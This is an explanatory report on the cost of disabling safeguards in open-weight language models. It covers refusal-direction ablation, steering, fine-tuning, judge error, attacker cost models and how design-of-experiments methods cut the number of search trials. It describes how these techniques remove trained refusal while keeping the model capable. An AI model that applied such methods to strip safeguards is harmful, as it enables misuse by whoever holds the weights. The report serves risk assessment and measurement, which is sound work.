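# How efficient search changes the cost of disabling safeguards in open-weight AI models

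## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the ways to alter them

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Most of the companies that build the strongest models keep this file private and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 are examples of these closed-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Current examples include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo.

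People have good reasons to want a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says that users can host the model privately, adapt it to particular tasks and rely on it because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs the weights.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's means of dealing with misuse. The operator of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, ban users and patch the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b,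 an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every copy already downloaded would still work. A developer can ship a content filter with open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter off, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of processing stages, called layers, which each add something to it based on its current values. These changing numbers are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using the same weights each time.

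A list of several thousand numbers can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the coordinates. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as a text's sentiment, topic or language, correspond at least roughly to directions. If a model has a direction for French, activations for French text lie further along it than activations for English text, and pushing the activations that way should make the output more French. Much of the work on altering models relies on this simple picture, which is only approximately true.

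### Trained refusal and missing knowledge

Trained refusal is the more common of the two safeguards that a developer can build into a model's weights. After a model has learned from an enormous body of text, its developer trains it further on examples in which harmful requests are politely refused. The model learns to decline such requests but keeps most of what it had learned about the subject. Jain and colleagues described the effect in 2023 as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model and that a little more training can restore.

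The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related biology text out of the data before training. The resulting models could not answer questions on the subject even when they did not refuse. An attacker would have to add the missing knowledge, because disabling refusals would not be enough. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

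Some methods, such as "unlearning" algorithms, fall between the two. They try to erase knowledge that a model already has, but the knowledge often comes back so quickly under further training that it was probably never erased.

### Steering, ablation and fine-tuning

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's activations or weights that alters its behaviour. Most interventions are unrelated to safeguards. Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to write more formally, and the model has a direction for formality, *v*, scaled to length one. Let *x* be the activations at some point in the network.

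Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. A small positive value makes the prose slightly stiffer, a negative value makes it chattier, and a value too far from zero in either direction ruins the text. Steering does not change the weights, so the model returns to its original behavior as soon as the steering stops.

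Ablation removes something. In the case of a direction, it subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*

The product *v* · *x* measures how far *x* extends along *v*, and the subtraction reduces that extent to zero. The model can no longer represent formality along *v*, though it may still represent it in other ways. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent and produces a model file that runs like any other.

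Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, here a set of formal replies. After each small batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the examples more likely. Each adjustment is called a step. Unlike steering and ablation, fine-tuning does not require knowledge of directions, and it can teach a model new facts and skills.

The three methods require different resources and skills. Steering and ablation need sets of contrasting prompts (formal and informal ones, in this case), enough computing power to run the model, and some understanding of its internals, but no training. Fine-tuning needs examples of the wanted output and noticeably more memory, since the hardware has to calculate changes to the weights as well as run the model. The skill involved is more routine, because fine-tuning is an everyday commercial activity. Casper and colleagues think it unclear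 whether finding suitable training data is much of an obstacle, and they note that even a run of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Those figures will not hold for the largest open-weight models, which need a rack of expensive chips just to run.

Fine-tuning is the longest-established way to get around safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning designed to undo ordinary safety training and unlearning has consistently succeeded within dozens of steps. People have already used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from thousands of published models. Casper and colleagues also list rarer kinds of tampering, such as deleting parts of a network and merging two models, which researchers have studied much less.

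### How refusal turned out to have a direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations that harmful and harmless instructions produced in 13 open chat models, from five families and with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found one direction that largely controlled refusal, even though such models decline requests on subjects as different as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most of a standard set of 100 harmful requests. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added, and one replied to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

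Ablating the direction stopped refusals, but that result alone could mean the researchers had damaged something that refusal needs. Adding the direction also made the model refuse requests it had no reason to refuse, which is good evidence that the direction itself controls refusal.

The method required no examples of harmful answers and no further training, and the models stayed coherent. Its success varied with the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the altered model answers, as scored by a judge) was 79% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the largest Llama 2 model, it was 4% with the standard system prompt and 63% without it. The higher figure is the more relevant measure of risk, because people who run the model themselves decide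 whether it has a system prompt.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions with an optimization method instead of taking the difference between two averages. They found several directions that worked independently of one another, and also whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and every direction in these cones controls refusal. Two directions at right angles can still interfere, because the later layers of the network mix them, so the researchers tested for independence by checking what happened to each direction when they ablated the other.

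In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories and computed a direction for each. Some categories concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions were quite dissimilar, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Ablation was more selective. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

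Refusing a request is different from recognizing that it is harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the two have separate directions, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. Defenders might be able to monitor this signal, but an attacker with the weights can delete the monitor too.

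Models represent refusal in a more complex way than "a single direction" suggests, but refusal is still about as easy to switch off as that description implied. A safeguard that relies on several directions occupies only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Why this invites search

Retraining a model is an open-ended project, but after 2024 part of the work of disabling refusal became more like adjusting a few settings. Someone chooses a direction, a place in the network and a strength, then runs the altered model on test requests and checks the results. Because a computer can score those results, it can also choose the settings.

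The choice of direction matters because most candidates are poor. Arditi and colleagues compared many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates of this type had side effects too large to be usable. Even good candidates have some side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the unaltered 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 61.1. Its score fell to 52.8 after ablation of a direction found by Arditi's method. With a direction from the newer optimization method it fell to 56.7, a drop about half as large. The number of attempts needed to find such improvements depends on the search method as well as the language model.

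### How capable the models are

This matters because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests on a scale comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the true gap to the frontier is probably longer. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

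The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and report that the best closed models had by then reached 171. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

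In July, AISI estimated from its tests that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that the newer Kimi model performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. AISI interprets this to mean that the gap has broadly held while the level of skill available to anyone has risen.

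The lag gives defenders time to prepare before abilities that first appeared behind filters and account bans become available without them. In AISI's July tests, though, refusals barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal. An attacker gains almost nothing from a clever search for ways to disable refusal when the model refuses so little to begin with.

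### The attacker

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about who is attacking and what they can do. The natural threat model for open-weight models assumes that the attacker has the weights. The attacker can then read every activation, change any parameter and run as many trials as their hardware allows. They work on a private machine, so nobody can count their failed attempts or close their account.

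The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the developer, who must choose a defence before release and cannot revise the copies already out. An attacker who studies the defence, reads the paper that describes it and adjusts is called adaptive, and a defence tested only against attackers who ignored it has not been tested well. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. On that view, a defender can only hope to make the work onerous, and tamper resistance is a matter of how many trials, how much computing and how much expertise an attacker needs.

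An attacker wants the altered model to stay capable. Crude changes can stop a model from refusing but also make its answers useless. Each trial therefore has two results, the attack success rate and the capability loss, which is the drop in the model's scores on ordinary tasks. The attacker needs a high success rate and a low capability loss in the same altered model.

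## What counts as a working intervention and what finding one costs

An intervention on a safeguard works if the altered model complies with many more harmful requests than before and keeps most of its ability. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, use this definition to compare how well 21 open-weight models withstand nine kinds of tampering. Written out, a setting *s* works if

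*A*(*s*) ≥ *a* and *L*(*s*) ≤ *b*

Here *A* is the attack success rate, *L* is the capability loss, and *a* and *b* are thresholds that the searcher chooses. TamperBench allows a loss of up to a tenth of the original score. Fewer settings meet stricter thresholds, so finding one takes more compute.

### Why the altered model must stay capable

Hossain and colleagues also looked at what happens without a limit on capability loss. Of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B they tried, the one with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on a ten-option multiple-choice test, down from 59% before the tampering. Guessing would get about 10%, so that version would be little use to anyone.

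Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised the scoring method behind that result. A second language model, the judge, reads the request and the answer. It records whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

*Refused* is either 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, plausible answer scores close to 1. The formula does not measure whether the answer is true. A damaged model can produce confident nonsense with invented quantities and steps, and a judge that does not know the subject may rate it highly.

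Souly and colleagues suspected that getting past a model's refusals generally makes it less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks, which are mostly ways of rewording a request to avoid a refusal, on Dolphin, a public model whose makers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that worked best on ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. These attacks changed only the prompt, so the result may not apply to steering or ablation, but the Qwen3 case shows that changes to the weights can do similar damage.

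*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines both requirements into a single score by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on a four-option test of related knowledge. Accuracy is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the test can measure what a model knows even if it would refuse to answer. A model with 90% compliance and 40% accuracy scores 0.36, the same as a model with 60% on both.

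When scores are low, multiplying accuracy by compliance can rank a ruined model above a much more knowledgeable one. A model that never refuses but guesses every answer, with 25% accuracy, scores 0.25, while a model with 80% accuracy and 30% compliance scores 0.24. Setting separate thresholds for accuracy and compliance avoids this problem but requires two measurements per trial. Hossain and colleagues found only a loose relation between changes in general test scores and changes in harmfulness, so a searcher cannot safely skip either measurement.

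### How judges and keyword counts err

The judge that needs the least compute is a keyword count, which treats an answer as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often used one. A keyword count needs almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it counts gibberish as compliance.

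A refusal rate also counts empty answers as compliance. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which tests a defence, reports genuine harmful answers from steered models, but also enough empty ones to make the headline success rates uncertain. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering was meant to make two small Qwen3 models refuse more. Refusals of unsafe requests rose with the steering strength, reaching 90% to 95% in the larger model, then fell to almost nothing as the strength increased further, probably because the steering had disrupted the models' reasoning. Anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have mistaken this failure for compliance.

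Souly and colleagues compared keyword counts with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the counts were too high by 0.48 on average, while their own StrongREJECT judge was too high by 0.01. Keyword counts also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. The reversed ranking is the more serious problem for a search because it would lead the searcher towards worse settings, whereas a constant overstatement would still leave the best setting ranked first.

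The two kinds of scoring also give different results for steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares them on the same answers from a steered Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Across four steering strengths, counting refusal phrases gave success rates between 64% and 91%, while HarmBench, a language model trained to judge such answers, gave rates between 23% and 50%. The test used only 22 requests, but phrase counting gave a far higher success rate at every strength.

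Trained or carefully instructed judges do better. Mu tested six of them on 730 human-labelled answers in two sets. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of answers in one set and 95% in the other, while StrongREJECT agreed on 90% and 93%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. On the harder set, which contained no outright refusals, human labellers had marked as failures 35% of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes.

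*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, with four judges performing only slightly better than chance against 6,642 human-labelled answers. The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The worse results may be more relevant to a search, because a searcher also selects from among flagged answers. The human labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, so even they could count instructions that would fail in practice as harmful.

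More attempts also produce more false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5.8% of failed answers, which was JADES's rate on the broader of Mu's two sets. If its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of 50 failed answers is 1 − 0.942⁵⁰, or 95%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that can try 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of one request. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful.

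### One setting, or the best of many

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if those probabilities are comparable. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. That comparison would be invalid, and papers on attacks often make a similar one when they compare the success rate of one attempt with that of the best of many.

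People can similarly confuse one intervention setting that works on most requests with a collection of settings that each work on some. If five steering strengths each get answers to a different fifth of the test requests, a researcher who picks the best strength for each request can report a 100% success rate, even though any single strength succeeds on only 20% of them.

The gap is large in real data as well. Souly and colleagues ran their jailbreaks on three models with normal safety training. When they chose the best jailbreak for each request, average scores were between 0.95 and 0.99. No single jailbreak scored above 0.74 on any model.

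In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) test each request at a range of steering strengths and count it as flipped if any strength changes the response in the intended way without garbling it. Their best direction scored 0.99 out of 1 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The rule is reasonable for comparing directions, which was their aim, but a model running at one fixed strength could do much worse.

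The per-request figure reflects a real threat, because a person who has the weights and wants one particular answer can try every setting on that request. However, each new request needs its own search, and the person has to recognize which answer is correct, which is hard for someone who didn't already know it. A single setting that works broadly needs only one search, and the person can build it into the model's weights and share them with others.

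### The cost of a search

The cost of finding such a setting has three parts:

*C* = *P* + *N* × *c* + *V*

*P* is the cost of preparation, which covers getting the model to run, collecting contrasting prompts and assembling the tests. *N* is the number of trials, and *c* is the cost of each one, including scoring. *V* is the cost of properly checking the best-scoring intervention at the end.

Random search is the natural baseline for *N*. Suppose that a share *q* of all the settings works and the searcher picks settings at random. One trial fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *N* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The probability of finding at least one working setting is therefore

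1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the searcher needs 14 trials if 20% of settings work, 59 if 5% work, and 299 if 1% work, or about 3/*q* trials, where *q* is the fraction of settings that work. The first success takes 1/*q* trials on average, but it can take much longer.

The share *q* can shrink quickly when several choices must all be right. If three parameters must each fall in the right fifth of their range, *q* is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the searcher needs 373 random trials for a 95% chance of at least one success. Nobody knows *q* in advance, but failures give some information about it. After 59 random trials without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the settings work, but cannot conclude that none do.

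The company that wants its customer-service model to write more formally can estimate what its search would cost. In each trial, the altered model writes 100 replies to customers, which a judge scores for formality, and answers 100 ordinary questions to check whether the steering has damaged it. At 300 tokens per answer, 50 trials produce 3 million tokens, which cost $3 at an invented price of $1 per million. Those 50 trials have a 92% chance of finding a working setting if 5% of settings work, and a 39% chance if 1% do.

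The next table gives the cost of a 95% chance of success at that price and at $20 per million tokens for a much larger model. Both prices are hypothetical.

| Share of settings that work | Trials needed | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.84 million | $0.84 | $16.80 |
| 5% | 59 | 3.54 million | $3.54 | $70.80 |
| 1% | 299 | 17.94 million | $17.94 | $358.80 |

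An attacker's arithmetic is the same, with harmful test requests in place of the customers' messages.

These figures exclude scoring, which is cheap only if a machine does it. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their test requests and score the results in about 15 minutes for less than $1. Having five people rate 1,361 answers cost $2,500, or about $1.84 per answer. At that rate, human scoring would cost more than $18,000 for all 10,000 answers in the 50-trial search, or about $370 for only the winning trial's 200 answers. It therefore makes sense to use an automated judge during the search and human raters only for the final check.

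The figures also leave out the searcher's time. If a skilled person spends one day on preparation, at a hypothetical $800 a day, that costs more than any search in the table. Guided search methods reduce *N*, but this barely lowers the total when a trial costs a few cents.

Efficient search methods matter more when each trial is expensive. A fine-tuning trial, for example, involves training the model as well as generating its test answers. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for most combinations of model and attack, but they did no search for one attack that optimizes the numerical form of the prompt, because each run cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. That attack might have done better with tuning. When trials cost that much, people may search only if they have a more efficient method.

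### Noise and the luck of the best trial

Each trial gives only an estimate of how well a setting works. If the true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a success rate near 50% is 5 percentage points when measured on 100 requests. About one measurement in twenty will be off by more than 10 points, and halving the error takes four times as many requests. With the 22 requests in the Gemma 2 steering test, the standard error near 50% is almost 11 points. HarmBench's success rate in that test fell from 50% to 41% between the two highest steering strengths, a difference of two requests that could easily be chance.

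Choosing the best of many noisy trials makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 settings all have a true success rate of exactly 50%, and a searcher tests each on 100 requests. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 61% on average, although it is no better than the others. The top score in a search is probably due partly to luck, so it will usually fall when the setting is tested again. Hossain and colleagues pick the best of 40 trials by its harmfulness score and report that same score, so their figures are probably a little too high.

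Testing the best-scoring setting on fresh requests removes the luck but not the judge's mistakes, because if the judge wrongly counts a setting's answers as successes on the first set of requests, it will probably do so on the second. A search can make this worse by favouring settings that benefit from those mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several prompt attacks during optimization and found no clear rise in how harmful people rated the answers. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, since on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The final check therefore needs people to read the answers, along with ability tests whose correct answers are known.

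A small test set is sometimes enough to find good settings, even though its results are noisy. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AUSteer, which adjusts at most 100 individual coordinates of a model's activations instead of shifting all of them along a direction. Its two main settings are the number of coordinates and the overall strength. Feng and colleagues tuned both for each task, first with a full sweep and then with a quick search on 100 examples.

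The unaltered 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 56.01% on five reasoning and arithmetic tasks. The full sweep raised the average to 61.34%, and the small search raised it to 61.03%, about 94% of the full sweep's improvement. For one of the tasks, the small search took around five minutes on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

A hundred examples cannot reliably separate settings that differ by a point or two. That precision was unnecessary here because the good settings performed similarly. On two of the tasks, performance varied by only about 1.5% across a broad range of both parameters, so picking a slightly wrong setting made little difference. These tasks also had clear right answers. Refusal is harder to judge reliably, and the range of settings that work may be narrower, so a small search might miss that range or choose a setting that only appears to be best.

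A compromise is to screen many settings on a small test and then retest the best few on a larger one. Testing 50 settings on 20 answers each and then the top five on 200 each takes 2,000 answers, compared with 10,000 for testing all 50 on 200 each. However, the first round may discard a good setting by chance.

### The cheapest route and the first success

An attacker does not care which method works. If fine-tuning costs less than a search for a steering setting, they will fine-tune, and if a few repeated requests are enough, as they were in AISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, they need not alter the model at all. The relevant cost is therefore the lowest across every available route:

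attacker's cost = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, …)

A defence that makes the cheapest attack a thousand times more expensive raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest attack. This is why Hossain and colleagues report the worst result for each model across all the attacks as well as the average. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ablating refusal was cheaper than fine-tuning and degraded answers to ordinary questions less. A model that resisted only fine-tuning would still be vulnerable to ablation.

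Often the easiest way to get a model without working safeguards is to use one that someone else has already altered. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin when they needed a model that would not refuse, and Mu ran five of the six judges on a ready-made "uncensored" Qwen model so that they would not refuse to read harmful text. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning user may accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose, and then publish the result.

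Once someone publishes an altered model, others can use it without repeating the search. If 1,000 people download the model produced by the most expensive search in the table, that search costs 36 cents per person. A high search cost therefore protects a model mainly by delaying the first published copy, and how long depends on the most skilled and determined person who tries. Later users still need hardware to run the model, or someone to host it for them.

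## How design of experiments reduces the number of trials

The number of trials a search needs depends partly on how the searcher chooses them. In random search, the searcher chooses each trial independently of the others. Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with planning a set of trials together, so that each result helps answer several questions.

Design of experiments grew out of farming research, where one trial took a plot of land and a full season. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, made a first attempt to set out its principles while working at Rothamsted, an English research station. Researchers at the time often said that an experiment should ask nature one question at a time. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, quotes Fisher's reply that nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire".

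Yates imagines two researchers working on a new crop. One tests fertilizers on the variety that seems best, and the other tests varieties with a standard fertilizer. After three years the second researcher announces that a different variety is better, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. If they had tested every variety with every amount of fertilizer, they would know, and each plot would have provided data on both questions.

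### Factors, levels and interactions

A factor is a setting that the experimenter changes, its levels are the values it takes, and the response is the measured result. In a steering experiment, strength could be a factor with a low and a high level, and the share of formal replies could be the response. A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Two factors with two levels each need four trials, but six such factors need 64.

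Yates illustrates the smallest case with an experiment on peas. Total yields were 317.3 without fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 on its own but only 19.6 when the peas also had potash. The average of these two increases, 33.7, is the main effect of nitrogen. Half the difference between them, −14.1, is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other.

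With low levels coded as −1 and high levels as +1, the usual model for two factors is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + error

If *b*₁₂ is zero, the factors act independently and their effects simply add up.

Experimenters also randomize the order of the trials. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a polishing machine that runs at one depth by day and another by night. If the workshop's temperature affects the results, the experimenter will wrongly attribute the effect to depth. In a language-model experiment, a software update or a change of judge halfway through could cause the same error.

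### One change at a time

The obvious alternative to a factorial design is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. With seven factors this takes eight trials: the baseline and one trial for each change. Each effect is the difference between two single results. If the noise in one result has variance *σ*², the variance of the difference is

*σ*² + *σ*² = 2*σ*²

A fractional factorial design, which uses a carefully chosen part of the full set of combinations, can also test seven factors in eight trials. Each factor is high in four trials and low in the other four, and the pattern is balanced so that the other factors' main effects cancel out. Each effect is now the difference between two averages of four results, with variance

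*σ*²/4 + *σ*²/4 = *σ*²/2

The variance of each estimate is a quarter as large because all eight results contribute to it. Getting the same precision by changing one factor at a time would take at least 27 trials, six at the baseline and three for each change.

Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, works through a cycling example from the standard textbook by Box, Hunter and Hunter. A cyclist timed eight rides up a hill while varying seven things, including seat height, gear, tyre pressure and whether he had eaten breakfast. Repeated rides varied by about 3 seconds, so each estimated effect had a standard deviation of about 2.1 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds if he had changed one thing at a time. Changing gear changed his time by 22.5 seconds, and switching on the dynamo that powered the lights added 12 seconds. The other five effects were each 3.5 seconds or less.

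In the earlier example of a steered model with 100 test requests and a success rate near 50%, *σ* is 5 percentage points. The standard error of an effect is then 7.1 points when testing one change at a time and 3.5 points with the fractional design. Testing one change at a time could match the fractional design's standard error with the same number of trials by using 400 requests in each, but this would require generating 3,200 answers instead of 800. But in fine-tuning, the training itself is also partly random, and more test requests do not average out that randomness.

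### Four factors in eight trials

Suppose a tester wants to steer a model towards talking about cooking and has four choices to make. Factor A is the layer (earlier or later), B is the strength (weaker or stronger), C is the text to steer (the reply only, or the prompt as well), and D is the source of the direction (recipes or conversations about food). A full factorial design would take 16 trials. The tester runs half of them, setting A, B and C in all eight combinations and giving D the sign of the product A × B × C. In each trial, the tester asks the model 100 ordinary questions and records the percentage of replies that mention cooking. The results here are invented.

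| Trial | A | B | C | D | Replies mentioning cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 18% |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 22% |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 34% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 50% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 24% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 24% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 28% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 56% |

The effect of B is the average of the four trials with strong steering (42%) minus the average of the four with weak steering (22%), or 20 points. Similarly, the interaction between A and B is the average of the four trials in which A and B have the same sign (37%) minus the average of the four in which their signs differ (27%).

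Running fewer trials makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In every one of the eight trials, A and B have the same sign exactly when C and D do. The 10-point result could therefore be an interaction between A and B, an interaction between C and D, or a mixture. Statisticians call such effects aliased or confounded. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* shows how to list them all from one rule, which in this design is that the product ABCD is always +1. Multiplying any letter by itself also gives +1, so multiplying ABCD by AB cancels A and B and leaves CD, the interaction aliased with AB.

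| What the calculation estimates | Result in points |
|---|---|
| A + BCD | 12 |
| B + ACD | 20 |
| C + ABD | 2 |
| D + ABC | 4 |
| AB + CD | 10 |
| AC + BD | 2 |
| AD + BC | −2 |

Each main effect shares its estimate only with an interaction among three factors, which is usually small. The standard error of each result is about 3.3 points, so the effects of C and D could easily be chance. Each interaction between two factors shares its estimate with another, here A and B with C and D. Since C seems to do almost nothing, an interaction between C and D is unlikely. The 10 points probably come from the interaction between A and B, which would mean that stronger steering helps more in the later layer.

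That conclusion is a guess about which effects are likely, and the tester can check it by trying a combination from the untested half. With A, B and C high and D low, the expected rate is about 52% if A and B interact and about 42% if C and D interact. The standard error with 100 replies would be 5 points, so the check needs more replies than the original trials.

The same eight trials can also measure capability loss if the tester adds some ordinary questions to each trial and repeats the subtractions on the new scores. Rocke describes an illustrative floor-wax experiment that recorded six responses in eight trials. One ingredient controlled haze and another controlled how well the wax stuck, so the experimenter could choose a level for each. Steering a model might be harder, because increasing the steering strength is likely to increase both the wanted behaviour and the capability loss.

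### Screening first, then mapping

Experimenters often begin with many factors and expect only a few to matter. A screening design identifies those few, which later experiments can study in detail. NIST's *How do you select an experimental design?* recommends screening first when there are five or more factors. Plackett–Burman designs, which date from 1946, can screen up to 11 factors in 12 trials, or up to 19 factors in 20 trials.

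Screening assumes that interactions are small compared with main effects. In the cycling example, the estimate of each main effect also included three interactions between pairs of factors. The 3.5 seconds attributed to the seat could equally have come from an interaction between the gear and the dynamo, the two factors with the largest effects. Running more trials reduces such overlaps, so designs that save more trials require stronger assumptions about interactions.

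Once only a few factors remain, a response-surface design maps how the result varies with them. Two levels are enough to fit a straight line, but a curve needs at least three. Testing every combination of four factors at three levels takes 81 trials, although a quadratic model has only 15 coefficients. A central composite design can estimate them with as few as 25 trials, made up of the 16 combinations of high and low levels, eight points along the axes and one in the centre.

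An option that takes fewer trials is to use the first results only to decide where to look next. Rocke describes an eight-trial experiment on the stability of a product that needed a rating of 25. The best of the eight reached only 20, but two factors, acid and catalyst concentration, had clear effects. The experimenters reduced both below the range they had tested and passed 25 within a few more trials. Extrapolating is riskier with steering strength, because too much steering ruins the text.

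Space-filling designs spread the trials across the whole range of each factor and make fewer assumptions about the shape of the response surface. In a common version, the Latin hypercube, the experimenter divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are trials and uses each slice once. Eight trials therefore test eight values of each factor instead of two. Effects are harder to calculate by hand from the results, but the results can reveal a bend or a peak between the extremes, and they are a good starting set for surrogate-guided search.

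### When screening fails

A two-level design, which tests each factor only at a low and a high setting, can miss a peak between them. Suppose steering works 10% of the time at low strength, 60% at medium strength and 10% at high strength. A two-level design would find that strength has no effect. Real models can behave this way. In the Qwen3 experiments described earlier, refusals rose with steering strength and then collapsed. NIST recommends adding a few trials at the centre of the range. If their results differ from the average of the others, the relationship is curved, though these trials do not show which factor is responsible.

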